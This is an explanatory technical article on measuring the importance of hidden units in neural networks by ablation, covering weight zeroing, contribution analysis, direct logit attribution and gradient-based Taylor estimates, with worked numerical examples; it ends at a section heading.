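# Measuring the importance of hidden units by removing them: what zeroing outgoing weights shows and where it misleads

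## What is measured when a hidden unit is removed?

An artificial neural network is a function that consists of many small computing elements, its units or neurons, in successive layers. The input layer holds the data (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), the output layer holds the result (a score for each thing the photograph might show), and everything in between is a hidden unit. A hidden unit does very little. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

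h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number h is the unit's activation on that input. In many image networks f is the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Older networks mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones.

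Nobody assigns jobs to hidden units, so after training we don't know what a given unit contributes. One way to find out is to remove the unit and see what changes. Mozer and Smolensky did this in the 1980s, in *Skeletonization*, with networks of a handful of units. The method is usually called ablation, a term that Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, take from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a piece of neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer.

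### Cutting a unit off

A unit affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights. If v is the weight from our unit to some unit in the next layer, then that next unit computes

f(v·h + terms from the other units + bias)

The product v·h is zero if either the outgoing weight v or the activation h is zero. In a plain feed-forward network, where each layer feeds only the next, setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero is therefore equivalent to fixing its activation at zero on every input. Both give the same sums in the next layer and the same values in every layer after it. Mozer and Smolensky wrote this operation as a gate, a coefficient that multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. The unit behaves normally when the coefficient is 1 and has no influence when it is 0. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov,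 Tyree and colleagues, 2016) applies the same kind of gate to large image classifiers.

If only a unit's incoming weights are zeroed, the unit may still send a constant to the next layer. Its output becomes f(b) for every input, which is 0.5 for a ReLU with a bias of 0.5. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 even without a bias, because the sigmoid of zero is one half. Meyes and colleagues zeroed the incoming weights in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They could equate this with removal because they had trained the network without biases and used ReLUs, which output zero when their input is zero. In VGG-19, a larger image network, they zeroed the biases as well.

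Even that may not be enough in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's total using statistics from the training data, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The shift acts as a second bias. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, point out that when the scale is zero, the unit still outputs a constant set by the shift. They fold that constant into the biases of the next layer before deleting anything. The VGG-19 of Meyes and colleagues had batch normalisation, so whether their procedure silenced a filter completely depends on whether the biases they zeroed included these shifts.

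Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights is not always equivalent to zeroing its activation. The two can differ, for example, when the network normalises across the units of a layer. Suppose three units have activations 3, 1 and 2, and the network subtracts their mean before the next layer reads them. The second unit then passes on 1 − 2 = −1. If the first activation is set to zero, the mean drops to 1 and the second unit passes on 0. Zeroing the weights that read the first unit's normalised value would have left the second unit at −1. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, this problem mostly does not arise for hidden units. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes out the computation, in which a neuron's activation is multiplied by its output weights with no normalisation in between. Normalisation happens further downstream,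 and the effect of removing the unit on that normalisation is part of what an ablation measures.

Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights doesn't fully remove the unit if its activation also travels along a skip connection. Skip connections carry a layer's values around the next block and add them back in afterwards, without passing them through any trained weights. If only the weights into the next block are zeroed, the activation still reaches later layers through the skip connection. Zeroing the activation before the paths divide removes it from both.

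What counts as a unit is also less obvious in convolutional networks, the standard design for images. These networks apply each small filter at every position of the image, which produces a map of activations called a channel. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, treat the entire channel as a single unit and clamp all of it at once. The channel's outgoing weights are the slice of every next-layer filter that is applied to it. In *ResRep* (2020), deleting the channel permanently also means removing its bias or normalisation entries and the corresponding inputs of the next layer.

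Finally, a zeroed weight can change again if training continues. The adjustment to an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation times the sensitivity of the loss to the sum that the weight feeds. Neither factor becomes zero just because the weight is zero, so the next training step can bring the unit back. People who enlarge trained networks rely on this. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) lists zeroed output weights among the standard ways to insert a new component that contributes nothing at first. Temel (2026), in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, notes that one such method, GradMax, gives the new unit a bias so that its zeroed outgoing weights have a gradient to follow. If the unit's activation is clamped to zero instead, the adjustment is also zero and the unit stays out. The two forms of removal therefore agree when the network is not trained further.

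### The removal effect

The removal effect of a unit is the output of the intact network minus the output after the ablation. (Zero is only one candidate for the value that replaces the activation.) Take the smallest case worth looking at, a network whose output is

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

and an input on which both activations are 1. The intact output is 1. Without the first unit it is −2, so that unit's removal effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. Without the second unit the output is 3, and the removal effect is 1 − 3 = −2. The first unit pushes the output up by 3, the second pushes it down by 2, and the two effects sum to 1, which is the output itself.

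The removal effects sum to the output because the readout is linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the activations. Deleting a term from a sum changes the total by exactly that term, whatever the other terms are, so the effect of removing a unit equals its activation times its outgoing weight. If the readout has a bias, the effects sum to the output minus the bias, since removing a unit doesn't change the bias. If there is another nonlinear function between the units and the output, the effects generally no longer add up this way.

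The effect also depends on the input. Removing the first unit has no effect on an input where its activation is 0, and over many inputs the average effect is 3 times the unit's average activation.

### Which number to compare

So far the number being compared is the output itself. Most experiments compare something else, and the choice can change the verdict on a unit. Here is the same two-unit network, scored by its squared error for two different correct answers:

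| Network | Output | Removal effect on output | Squared error if the correct answer is 1 | Squared error if the correct answer is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Without unit 1 | −2 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Without unit 2 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

The second unit's effect on the output is −2 whether the correct answer is 1 or 3, but removing the unit raises the error in the first case and lowers it in the second. The effect on the output depends only on the network and the input, while the effect on the error also depends on the target. A useful unit keeps the error low, so the intact network's error minus the ablated network's error is negative. Mozer and Smolensky therefore defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it.

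Accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right, is the most familiar score, but it is coarse. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that was active on beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on photographs of youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. Averaging over classes can also hide effects of opposite sign. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, removing one of the 20 units in the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

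Language models can be scored in more ways. For every token (word or piece of a word) that might come next, the model computes an unbounded score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer to measure the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. They do so because the last stretch of a transformer is roughly a sum of contributions, much as in the additive example above. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, while the change it causes in a probability depends on the starting probability. With two candidate answers, adding 2 to an answer's logit raises its probability from 27 to 73 per cent if it was one point behind, but from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent if it was five points ahead. Accuracy is worse in this respect, because it doesn't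 change until some contribution crosses the threshold, and the whole change is then attributed to that contribution. The logit difference can also mislead, since it can rise merely because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores and looking at where their results conflict.

Another option is to compare the whole output distribution before and after the unit is removed, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it detects any change in the probabilities. But it doesn't show the direction of a change, and it includes many changes that the experimenter may not care about.

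The choice of measure can matter a lot, as it does for the "entropy neurons" that Stolfo and colleagues studied in models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2. When they replaced the activation of one of these neurons with its average, the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens) changed substantially, but the most likely token hardly ever did. A count of changed predictions would therefore miss these neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a similar pattern for three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating them together had a disproportionately larger effect on entropy than on loss.

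A unit's measured importance also depends on whether the sign of the change in loss is kept, and on whether it is dropped before or after averaging over inputs. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish the signed change, which favours deleting units whose absence lowers the loss, from the absolute change, which treats any change in either direction as a reason to keep the unit. They report that pruning by absolute change gave better accuracy, which is a little surprising, since the signed version removes harmful units first. But "absolute change" is ambiguous. Suppose removing a unit raises the loss by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Molchanov and colleagues, in their exact version of the measure, average first and then drop the sign, which gives 0. Stolfo and colleagues drop the sign on each input and then average, which gives 1. Both numbers are correct, so readers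 can't tell which was measured if a paper reports only "the importance" of a unit. Some work avoids the issue by using single inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), for instance, scores an ablation by the logit of the model's top token on a given input.

### Understanding and pruning

Mozer and Smolensky wanted to understand a network's behaviour, and also to improve its performance by trimming the least relevant units. The second aim grew into the field of pruning, which tries to make networks smaller and faster with little loss of accuracy. Both aims start from the same measurement but place different requirements on it.

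Removing a unit can make a network easier to describe but less accurate, as one of their examples shows. A network has four binary inputs, A to D, and its output should be on when A and B are both on or, as the only exception, when all four inputs are off. With two hidden units, training produces a solution in which one unit handles the rule and the other the exception. Without the second unit, the network follows a one-line rule and gets 15 of the 16 input patterns right. That may suit someone who wants a description of the network, but it introduces an error for someone who has to use it. The reverse is true of the bed unit. Removing it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which makes it a good candidate for pruning, but its effect on bedrooms and youth hostels is what a person trying to understand the network would want to find.

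Pruning usually ends with retraining, so what matters is how well the smaller network can perform afterwards, while the removal effect measures how badly it performs right after the cut. Meyes and colleagues found that a single round of retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80 per cent of the filters in one layer gone. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models to test whether the loss right after pruning predicts performance after retraining. In the typical experiment they removed many different random combinations of half the filters in each layer, recorded the training loss, retrained every pruned network, and checked whether the best combinations before retraining were still the best after it. The ranking held up to some extent for very small networks on easy tasks. The correlation was negligible from ResNet56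 on CIFAR-10 upwards, although that is still a small network and a small set of photographs by present standards.

This weakens the case for using removal effects to decide what to prune, though the experiments concern large groups of filters, not single units. It matters much less for understanding what a unit does in the existing network, because retraining changes the weights throughout and so produces a different network.

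## Can a unit's contribution be read from its activation and outgoing weights?

Measuring removal effects one by one is slow because each unit needs its own pass through the data. For n units and p training patterns, Mozer and Smolensky estimate that this takes on the order of n × p presentations. Multiplying each unit's activation by its outgoing weights takes little extra computation, since one ordinary pass produces all the activations and the weights are already known. In a network like y = 3h₁ − 2h₂, this product, the unit's direct contribution, exactly equals the effect of removing the unit. In other networks, its accuracy depends on what lies between the unit and the output.

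### Contribution analysis

In 1989 Sanger proposed using the product of a unit's activation and its outgoing weight to understand networks, and called the method contribution analysis. Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* describes a contribution as the output weight times the activation of the sending unit times the sign of the correct output. The product is more informative than either factor alone because a unit has little effect on an output if either its activation or its weight is small. The sign makes a contribution positive when it pushes the output towards the correct answer. Sanger tried this on a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. He computed a contribution for every combination of hidden unit, output unit and input. He then took the slice for a single hidden unit or a single output and summarised it with principal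 components analysis, which finds the few directions along which a table of numbers varies most.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to cascade-correlation networks. These grow during training by recruiting hidden units one at a time, and each new unit receives input from all the input units and all the hidden units recruited before it. Every unit, including the input units, also connects directly to the output, so hidden activations alone show only part of what determines the output. Contributions include these direct connections. In three networks that learned to add two integers and compare the sum with a third, the hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". It didn't need to add the integers, because units already sum their inputs. Across their tasks, networks with different weights and different numbers of hidden units drew much the same distinctions.

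Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, later dropped the sign of the target, since a trained network doesn't use the target to compute its output. They also stopped standardising the contributions. Standardising divides each contribution by its spread over the inputs, and because the weight is the same on every input, its size cancels out. That leaves an analysis of activations, which Sanger had wanted to improve on. With the weights kept in, two components separated two interlocking spirals, except for 11 of the 97 points on each. Earlier versions of the analysis had not separated the spirals at all.

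### When the product equals the removal effect

What held for the two-unit network holds for any output of the form

y = b + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

where removing unit j takes away the term vⱼhⱼ and nothing else. This rests on two assumptions. The output is linear in the activations, and the unit has no other route to the output, such as another hidden unit that reads it.

The cascade networks violate the second assumption. In a network with y = 2h₁ + 3h₂, where h₂ = ReLU(h₁) and h₁ = 1, the first unit's contribution is 2, but removing it also sets h₂ to 0, so the output falls from 5 to 0. The contributions that Shultz and Elman analysed therefore describe the direct connections to the output, and removing a unit that was recruited early may change the output by a quite different amount.

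Linearity fails more often. In a network with several hidden layers, removing a unit changes the next unit's total by exactly v·h, but the effect on the output depends on how that next unit and everything after it respond. Even a single sigmoid at the output can make the removal effect differ from v·h. If the total going into the sigmoid is 4, the output is 0.98. Removing a contribution of 2 lowers it to 0.88, and removing a contribution of 6 lowers it to 0.12. The second contribution is three times as large as the first, but removing it has more than eight times the effect.

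In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria divides each contribution by the total as a rule of thumb for networks with nearly binary outputs. If the ratio is above 1, removing the contribution changes the sign of the total and so flips the output. In a simple example network, the share of input patterns with at least one such contribution was 100 per cent when the network had the minimum number of hidden units and fell to zero with more than 150. So a contribution large enough to flip the output of a small network can be negligible in a large one, and judging its importance requires knowing the total.

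A unit's activation times its outgoing weight can also mislead because softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, makes each probability depend on all the logits. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5 and its only rival a logit of 3, which gives the right answer a probability of 88 per cent. If a unit's product is 4 for both logits, removing it leaves logits of 1 and −1, and the probability is still 88 per cent. Another unit may contribute nothing to the right answer's logit but lower the rival's, in which case removing it lowers the right answer's probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces a language model's logits back to its components and acknowledges that, because it stops before the softmax, it misses components that work by suppression. With two candidates, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the unit feeds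 the logits linearly, subtracting the rival's product from the right answer's gives exactly the amount by which removing the unit lowers that difference.

Normalisation can make a unit's product differ from its removal effect, even for logits. Suppose the last layer holds the vector (3, 4), the network divides it by its length, 5, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. A unit that added (0, 4) to this vector has a product of 0, because it added nothing to the first coordinate. Without the unit, the vector is (3, 0), its length is 3 and the logit is 1. The removal effect is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, due entirely to the change in length.

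### Large weights on unimportant units

Mozer and Smolensky started from an even simpler idea, looking only at the outgoing weights. They gave four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may still be unimportant, and the table has a small numerical example of each. The unit's activation is 1 in every row except the last, and the ReLU units stay positive with or without that unit.

| Reason | Example | Activation × weight | Removal effect on the output |
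|---|---|---|---|
| The effects cancel | The unit feeds two ReLU units, and the output is one minus the other | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| The receiving unit is saturated | The unit feeds a sigmoid whose other inputs sum to 10, and the output is the sigmoid's activation | 5 | 0.00005 |
| The receiver's own outgoing weight is small | The unit feeds a ReLU unit with an outgoing weight of 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
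| The activation is nearly constant | The activation is always 1.00 or 1.02, and the unit feeds the output directly | 10.0 or 10.2 | 10.0 or 10.2, but at most 0.1 after adding 10.1 to the output's bias |

Multiplying the outgoing weights by the activation helps only with units that have large weights but are hardly ever active, a case that isn't in the table. It doesn't help with cancellation, saturation or weak receivers, since the figures in the third column are already products of the two.

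The nearly constant unit is a different case, because removing it does have a large effect. The output loses the roughly 10 that the unit supplies. The objection is that a bias could supply the same amount, so the unit isn't needed. Oddly, the relevance measure that Mozer and Smolensky went on to propose doesn't meet this objection. Zeroing the unit removes the constant too, so the error may rise steeply even though a bias would make up for the loss. Whether such a unit counts as important depends on what replaces its activation.

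Their cue-salience experiment compares weights with measured relevance for input units rather than hidden ones. The network had four inputs, A to D, one hidden unit and one output. Across the ten training patterns, the inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0 with the correct output, and A alone was enough to solve the task. Averaged over 100 replications with different starting weights, the weights from the inputs to the hidden unit followed these correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The relevance of A was 5.36, while that of the other three was close to zero. Removing B made almost no difference, even though its weight was more than a third of A's.

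This is probably because the average weights of B, C and D add up to less than A's, so they can't change the sign of the sum while A is present (leaving the bias aside). Contribution analysis would have been as misleading as the weights here, because the inputs were always −1 or 1, which made the product of activation and weight the same size as the weight on every pattern.

Segee and Carter, in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* (1991), took a more favourable view of weights. They trained networks of 150 to 250 weights, with one to three hidden layers, to output the sine of a single input. They zeroed each weight in turn, recorded the rise in error, and compared the results with the sizes of the weights and with Mozer and Smolensky's quick, gradient-based estimate of relevance. The size of a unit's weights was as reliable a guide to its relevance as the estimate, and required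 no extra computation. They accept that an irrelevant unit could have large weights, but report that this "does not seem to occur in practice". However, even the most relevant units had some weights that the network could lose with virtually no effect.

The two results are compatible. Mozer and Smolensky built a task with partly redundant inputs, while Segee and Carter's networks had only one input and one output. In those with a single hidden layer, each hidden unit therefore had one outgoing weight, so its effect couldn't be cancelled through another path or weakened by connections in a later layer. Segee and Carter's finding is good evidence about small networks that fit a smooth curve, but it is too limited to rely on for a network with thousands of units per layer and many outputs.

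### A running score for replacing units

There is a modern use of the product in which speed matters more than accuracy. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021), in *Continual Backprop*, studied networks that keep learning while their data change, and found that such networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Their remedy is to keep replacing the least useful hidden units with fresh ones that have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. To decide which units to replace, the algorithm keeps a score for each unit and updates it at every step:

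score ← η · score + (1 − η) · |h| · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

Here h is the unit's current activation, w₁ to wₘ are its outgoing weights, and η, a number just below 1 such as 0.99, makes the score a running average. The reasoning is that if a unit contributes little to the next unit's total, other units' contributions can outweigh it.

The score takes little compute because training already provides the activation and the weights. The whole algorithm has the same computational complexity as ordinary training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, ran it on networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units each, where a typical setting replaced one unit per layer every five examples. Measuring the effect of removing each of the 6,000 units that often would be impractical, and the results would soon be out of date.

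A second version of the score handles the nearly constant unit by replacing |h| with the distance between h and its running average. In the example from the table, the plain score settles at about 10.1, while the corrected score settles at 0.1, the part of the contribution that a bias can't supply. The 2021 version relies on further training to move the constant part into the bias. The 2023 version adds the unit's average contribution directly to the biases of the receiving units when it removes the unit.

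The score still doesn't account for cancellation, saturation or weak receivers. It adds up absolute values, so opposing effects can't offset each other, and it doesn't include what the receiving units do with their input. The final score also divides by the summed size of the incoming weights, on the grounds that a unit with small incoming weights can change its function faster. It therefore doesn't measure contribution alone. If two units contribute equally, the one with twice the incoming weight gets half the score.

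These faults may not matter much for choosing which units to replace, because all three can give an unimportant unit a high score, and the algorithm replaces only low-scoring units. A ReLU unit that is never active scores zero, and the algorithm is right to replace it. But an important unit could get a low score if it sends a small signal to a receiver with very large outgoing weights. In the 2023 experiments with a long sequence of scrambled-digit tasks, continual backpropagation was the only method tested whose accuracy did not decline. This result supports the algorithm as a whole, but it doesn't test whether the score ranks units by the effect of removing them.

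### Direct logit attribution

For language models the same product goes by the name of direct logit attribution. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the sum and compares it with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's logit. A neuron adds its activation times its vector of outgoing weights to the stream, so its direct contribution to a token's logit is

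activation × (outgoing weights · token vector) × normalisation scale

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Any learned gain in the normalisation goes into the token vector.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, use this formula to repair a language model that had become overconfident after too much fine-tuning. They find the neurons that most raise the logits of the overconfident tokens and reset those neurons to their values before fine-tuning. To make the contributions add up, they freeze the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model, and they check that the sum reproduces the actual logit. This check doesn't show what would happen if a neuron were removed, because removing one would change the scale for all the others. Liu and colleagues treat the numbers as a way of ranking neurons, not as a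 full causal explanation.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measures the error from freezing the scale by comparing direct logit attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small (a head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one). It computes the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final sum and normalising again. On 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the error was zero. These figures are for whole heads in a small, old model. The smaller outputs of single neurons don't remove the problem, though, because the change in the scale generally shrinks in proportion to what the component writes, just as the product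 does.

Entropy neurons are an extreme case because they have large outgoing weights but affect all logits about equally. The product of activation and outgoing weights therefore explains almost nothing about why the model prefers one token to another. Yet removing any of the top three in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss. The effect disappeared in the version without normalisation, which confirms that these neurons acted through the normalisation scale.

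Direct logit attribution also misses cancellation by later layers, which may read what a component writes into the residual stream and write the opposite. If a unit adds 5 to a logit and a later component subtracts 4.5 in response, the unit's direct attribution is 5, but removing the unit lowers the logit by only 0.5.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this kind of erasure in a four-layer language model. They tracked how much of one first-layer attention head's output remained in the residual stream after each later step. Nearly all of it survived until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased about 91 per cent of it (the median over 300 text samples). To test whether these heads were responding to the first one, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input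 that later heads used to compute what to write. With this change, 91 per cent of the output remained after the third layer's heads had written, compared with 12 per cent normally.

Erasure made direct logit attribution misleading in a test by Janiak and colleagues. They wrote four prompts whose most likely next token matched the direction in which the first-layer head usually writes. One was a sentence about a cupboard that ends naturally in "bottom". The head favoured the right token each time, according to the attribution. They then fed the head unrelated text, and its attribution hardly changed, whereas the same test greatly changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads. The head was evidently not using the prompt to choose the token. Its contribution was close to a constant, so Mozer and Smolensky's objection about constant activations applies here too. Janiak and colleagues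 studied one head in one small model and don't claim that erasure is common. They advise testing prompts with different correct answers and checking the attribution by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input.

Newer work on larger models suggests that the product can identify a group of components that matter together, even if it is unreliable for each one. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families long texts containing one relevant statement, and asked questions that the models could link to that statement only by its meaning, not by shared words. They scored each attention head by its direct contribution to the correct token from the relevant statement, minus its contribution from an average stretch of the other text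 of the same length. Then they disabled the top heads by replacing the signal that steers their attention with an average. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the heads chosen by the best alternative ranking, which used attention patterns, lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads barely changed it.

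As a control, Gema and colleagues also disabled the heads at the bottom of their ranking, which contributed just as strongly to the correct token's logit but drew mainly on the irrelevant text. The answers stayed about as good as before, so the size of the heads' contribution was not enough to predict whether disabling them would harm the answers. The ranking of individual heads also depended on the method used. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the new top ten shared only two heads with the original in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore describe their selected heads as a circuit that matters collectively, and don't claim that the model depends on each one.

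## How can removal effects be estimated without removing every unit?

Removing units one at a time takes an extra pass for every unit and every input, which is manageable with a handful of units but not with a modern language model. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which of these units mattered on each of ten million prompts. Removing every unit in turn would have taken about 4.6 trillion passes. They instead used an estimate that scores all the units at once, with one forward and one backward pass per prompt. The idea behind this estimate goes back to Mozer and Smolensky.

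### The slope of the gate

Let α be the value of the gate on a unit's activation, 1 when open and 0 when shut. The unit's relevance is then the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. Finding the error at α = 0 is the expensive part. Mozer and Smolensky avoid it by taking the slope of the error at α = 1 and assuming that the error follows a straight line from there to α = 0:

relevance ≈ −dE/dα, taken at α = 1

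The sign is negative because shutting the gate lowers α. The gate never moves, so the network stays unchanged. Backpropagation, which training uses to find how sensitive the error is to each weight, can compute the slopes for all the gates in one backward pass.

The slope has a simple form. If the gate closes by 1 per cent, the signal to the next layer drops by 1 per cent of h. The effect on the error is that drop times dE/dh, the gradient, which is the change in error per unit of change in the signal. So dE/dα = h · dE/dh, and for any output y

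removal effect ≈ h · dy/dh

This estimate is called gradient times activation, and Molchanov and colleagues later used it to prune image classifiers. It is also called a first-order Taylor estimate. A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its slope, curvature and higher-order terms, and this estimate uses only the slope. In a plain feed-forward network, you get the same value by multiplying each of the unit's outgoing weights by that weight's gradient and adding the results.

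Activation times gradient uses the slope of the entire path to the output, while activation times outgoing weight uses only the first step. This fixes most of the cases in which large outgoing weights are misleading. If a unit's effects cancel, the gradient is zero. If the receiving unit has an outgoing weight of 0.001, the gradient includes that factor. If other inputs saturate the receiving unit, both the gradient and the true effect are close to zero. The nearly constant unit is the exception, but its score of about 10 is still its true removal effect.

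Mozer and Smolensky found that the slope fluctuated strongly during training, so they used a running average that combined 80 per cent of the old value with 20 per cent of the new one at each step. In their cue-salience experiment, the estimate was correctly highest for input A, but it was only 0.46, while the input's actual relevance was 5.36. The estimates for the other three inputs were between −0.03 and 0.01.

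The order of the estimates may be enough for choosing what to remove. In another task, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features. Either of two pairs of features was sufficient, but six of the features were partly correlated with the answer, and the trained network used nearly all seven. The researchers repeatedly removed the input with the lowest estimate and retrained the network until two inputs were left. All 100 runs ended with one of the two sufficient pairs. Random removal would succeed in 9.5 per cent of runs, since two of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient, and other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50 to 90 per cent.

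### Why squared error reversed a ranking

The estimate also depends on how the error is defined, as Mozer and Smolensky found with the network with one hidden unit for a rule and another for its single exception. They measured relevance using a linear error, the absolute distance between the output and its target. Over 100 runs, the rule unit's score averaged 1.49 and the exception unit's averaged 0.17, consistent with the rule covering many more patterns. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit scored slightly higher.

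The reason is that the slope of a squared error is proportional to the error that remains. If the target is t and the output is o, the slope of (t − o)² is −2(t − o) times the slope of the output, and it vanishes as the output approaches the target. The absolute error keeps the same slope however close the output gets. Suppose a single unit supplies the whole output, the target is 1, and removing the unit sends the output to 0:

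| Output with the unit | True rise in squared error | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True rise in absolute error | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The unit matters about equally in both rows, but with squared error the first-order estimate is nine times as large in the second row, only because the network fits that pattern less well. In the rule-plus-exception task, the network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and dominated the relevance scores. Mozer and Smolensky kept training with squared error but estimated relevance with a separate backward pass that used the linear error.

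Other losses have a similar problem. When training on the loss alone has fully converged, the gradient for each weight averages to zero over the training data. A unit's estimate is a sum of its outgoing weights times their gradients, so it also averages to zero for every unit, however much the loss would rise without that unit. Dropping the sign of each input's estimate before averaging avoids this, but the result no longer shows whether the unit helps or harms.

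### Adding the curvature

Another remedy is to keep the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for the change in the slope along the way:

relevance ≈ −h · E′ + ½ · h² · E″

Here E′ is the gradient of the error with respect to the activation, and E″ is the error's curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes. At a minimum of the error, the gradient is zero but the error rises on both sides, and the second term measures how steeply. In the table above, the second-order estimate is exact because the output is linear in the gate, which makes the squared error quadratic in the gate.

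*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) applies the same formula to single weights to decide which ones a continually learning network should protect and which it can safely change. The computation needed to calculate the curvature exactly grows with the square of the number of weights, so the paper uses an approximation for which it grows only in proportion to that number.

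To check the estimates, Elsayed and Mahmood trained a small ReLU network on a simple problem with squared error. At every step they ranked the weights by each estimate and compared the rankings with the one obtained by actually zeroing each weight. The second-order estimate agreed best throughout. The first-order estimate became less accurate once learning levelled off, which they attribute to gradients that zigzag near the solution. Ranking weights by their size agreed only slightly with the true order, and less as training went on. These results support including the second-order term, but only for individual weights in one small network. In their larger experiments they mostly used the first-order estimate, to be fair to competing methods that also use first-order information.

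### When the slope at one point is not enough

A first-order estimate can be far off even when the quantity of interest is the output itself. Suppose

y = tanh(3h)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the unit's activation is 1. The output is 0.995. Without the unit it is 0, so the removal effect is 0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at h = 1, where its slope is 0.03, and gradient times activation is therefore only 0.03. The second-order estimate is 0.12, which is better but still far too low.

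In the earlier case of a saturated receiver, a near-zero estimate was correct because other inputs kept the receiver saturated without the unit. Here the unit causes the saturation. The slope at h = 1 is close to zero in both cases, so we can't tell from the slope whether removing the unit would have a large effect or none.

ReLUs cause similar errors in the first-order estimate when removing a unit switches a later one on or off. If y = ReLU(1 − 2h) and h = 1, the output and slope are both 0, so the estimate is 0. But removing the unit raises the output to 1, because the unit was keeping the later one off. The estimate can also be too large. If y = ReLU(h − 1) and h = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the estimate is 1.1, but removing the unit lowers the output by only 0.1. The estimate is exact when no later ReLU switches and everything else between the unit and the output is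 linear.

The error in the tanh example disappears if the slope is measured all the way from h = 0 to h = 1 instead of only at the end. At h = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 the slopes are 2.745, 1.461, 0.542, 0.175 and 0.054. Their average is 0.995, which matches the removal effect to three decimals. This works for any smooth function, because the integral of a slope is the total change:

y(1) − y(0) = ∫₀¹ (dy/dh) dh

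Integrating the gradient this way takes more computation than removing the unit, which needs only one forward pass. The five slopes are measured along one unit's path, with everything before that unit held fixed, so each additional unit needs its own path and five more backward passes. The method takes less computation than removal only if all units share the same path, but then it no longer gives their separate removal effects.

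### Conductance

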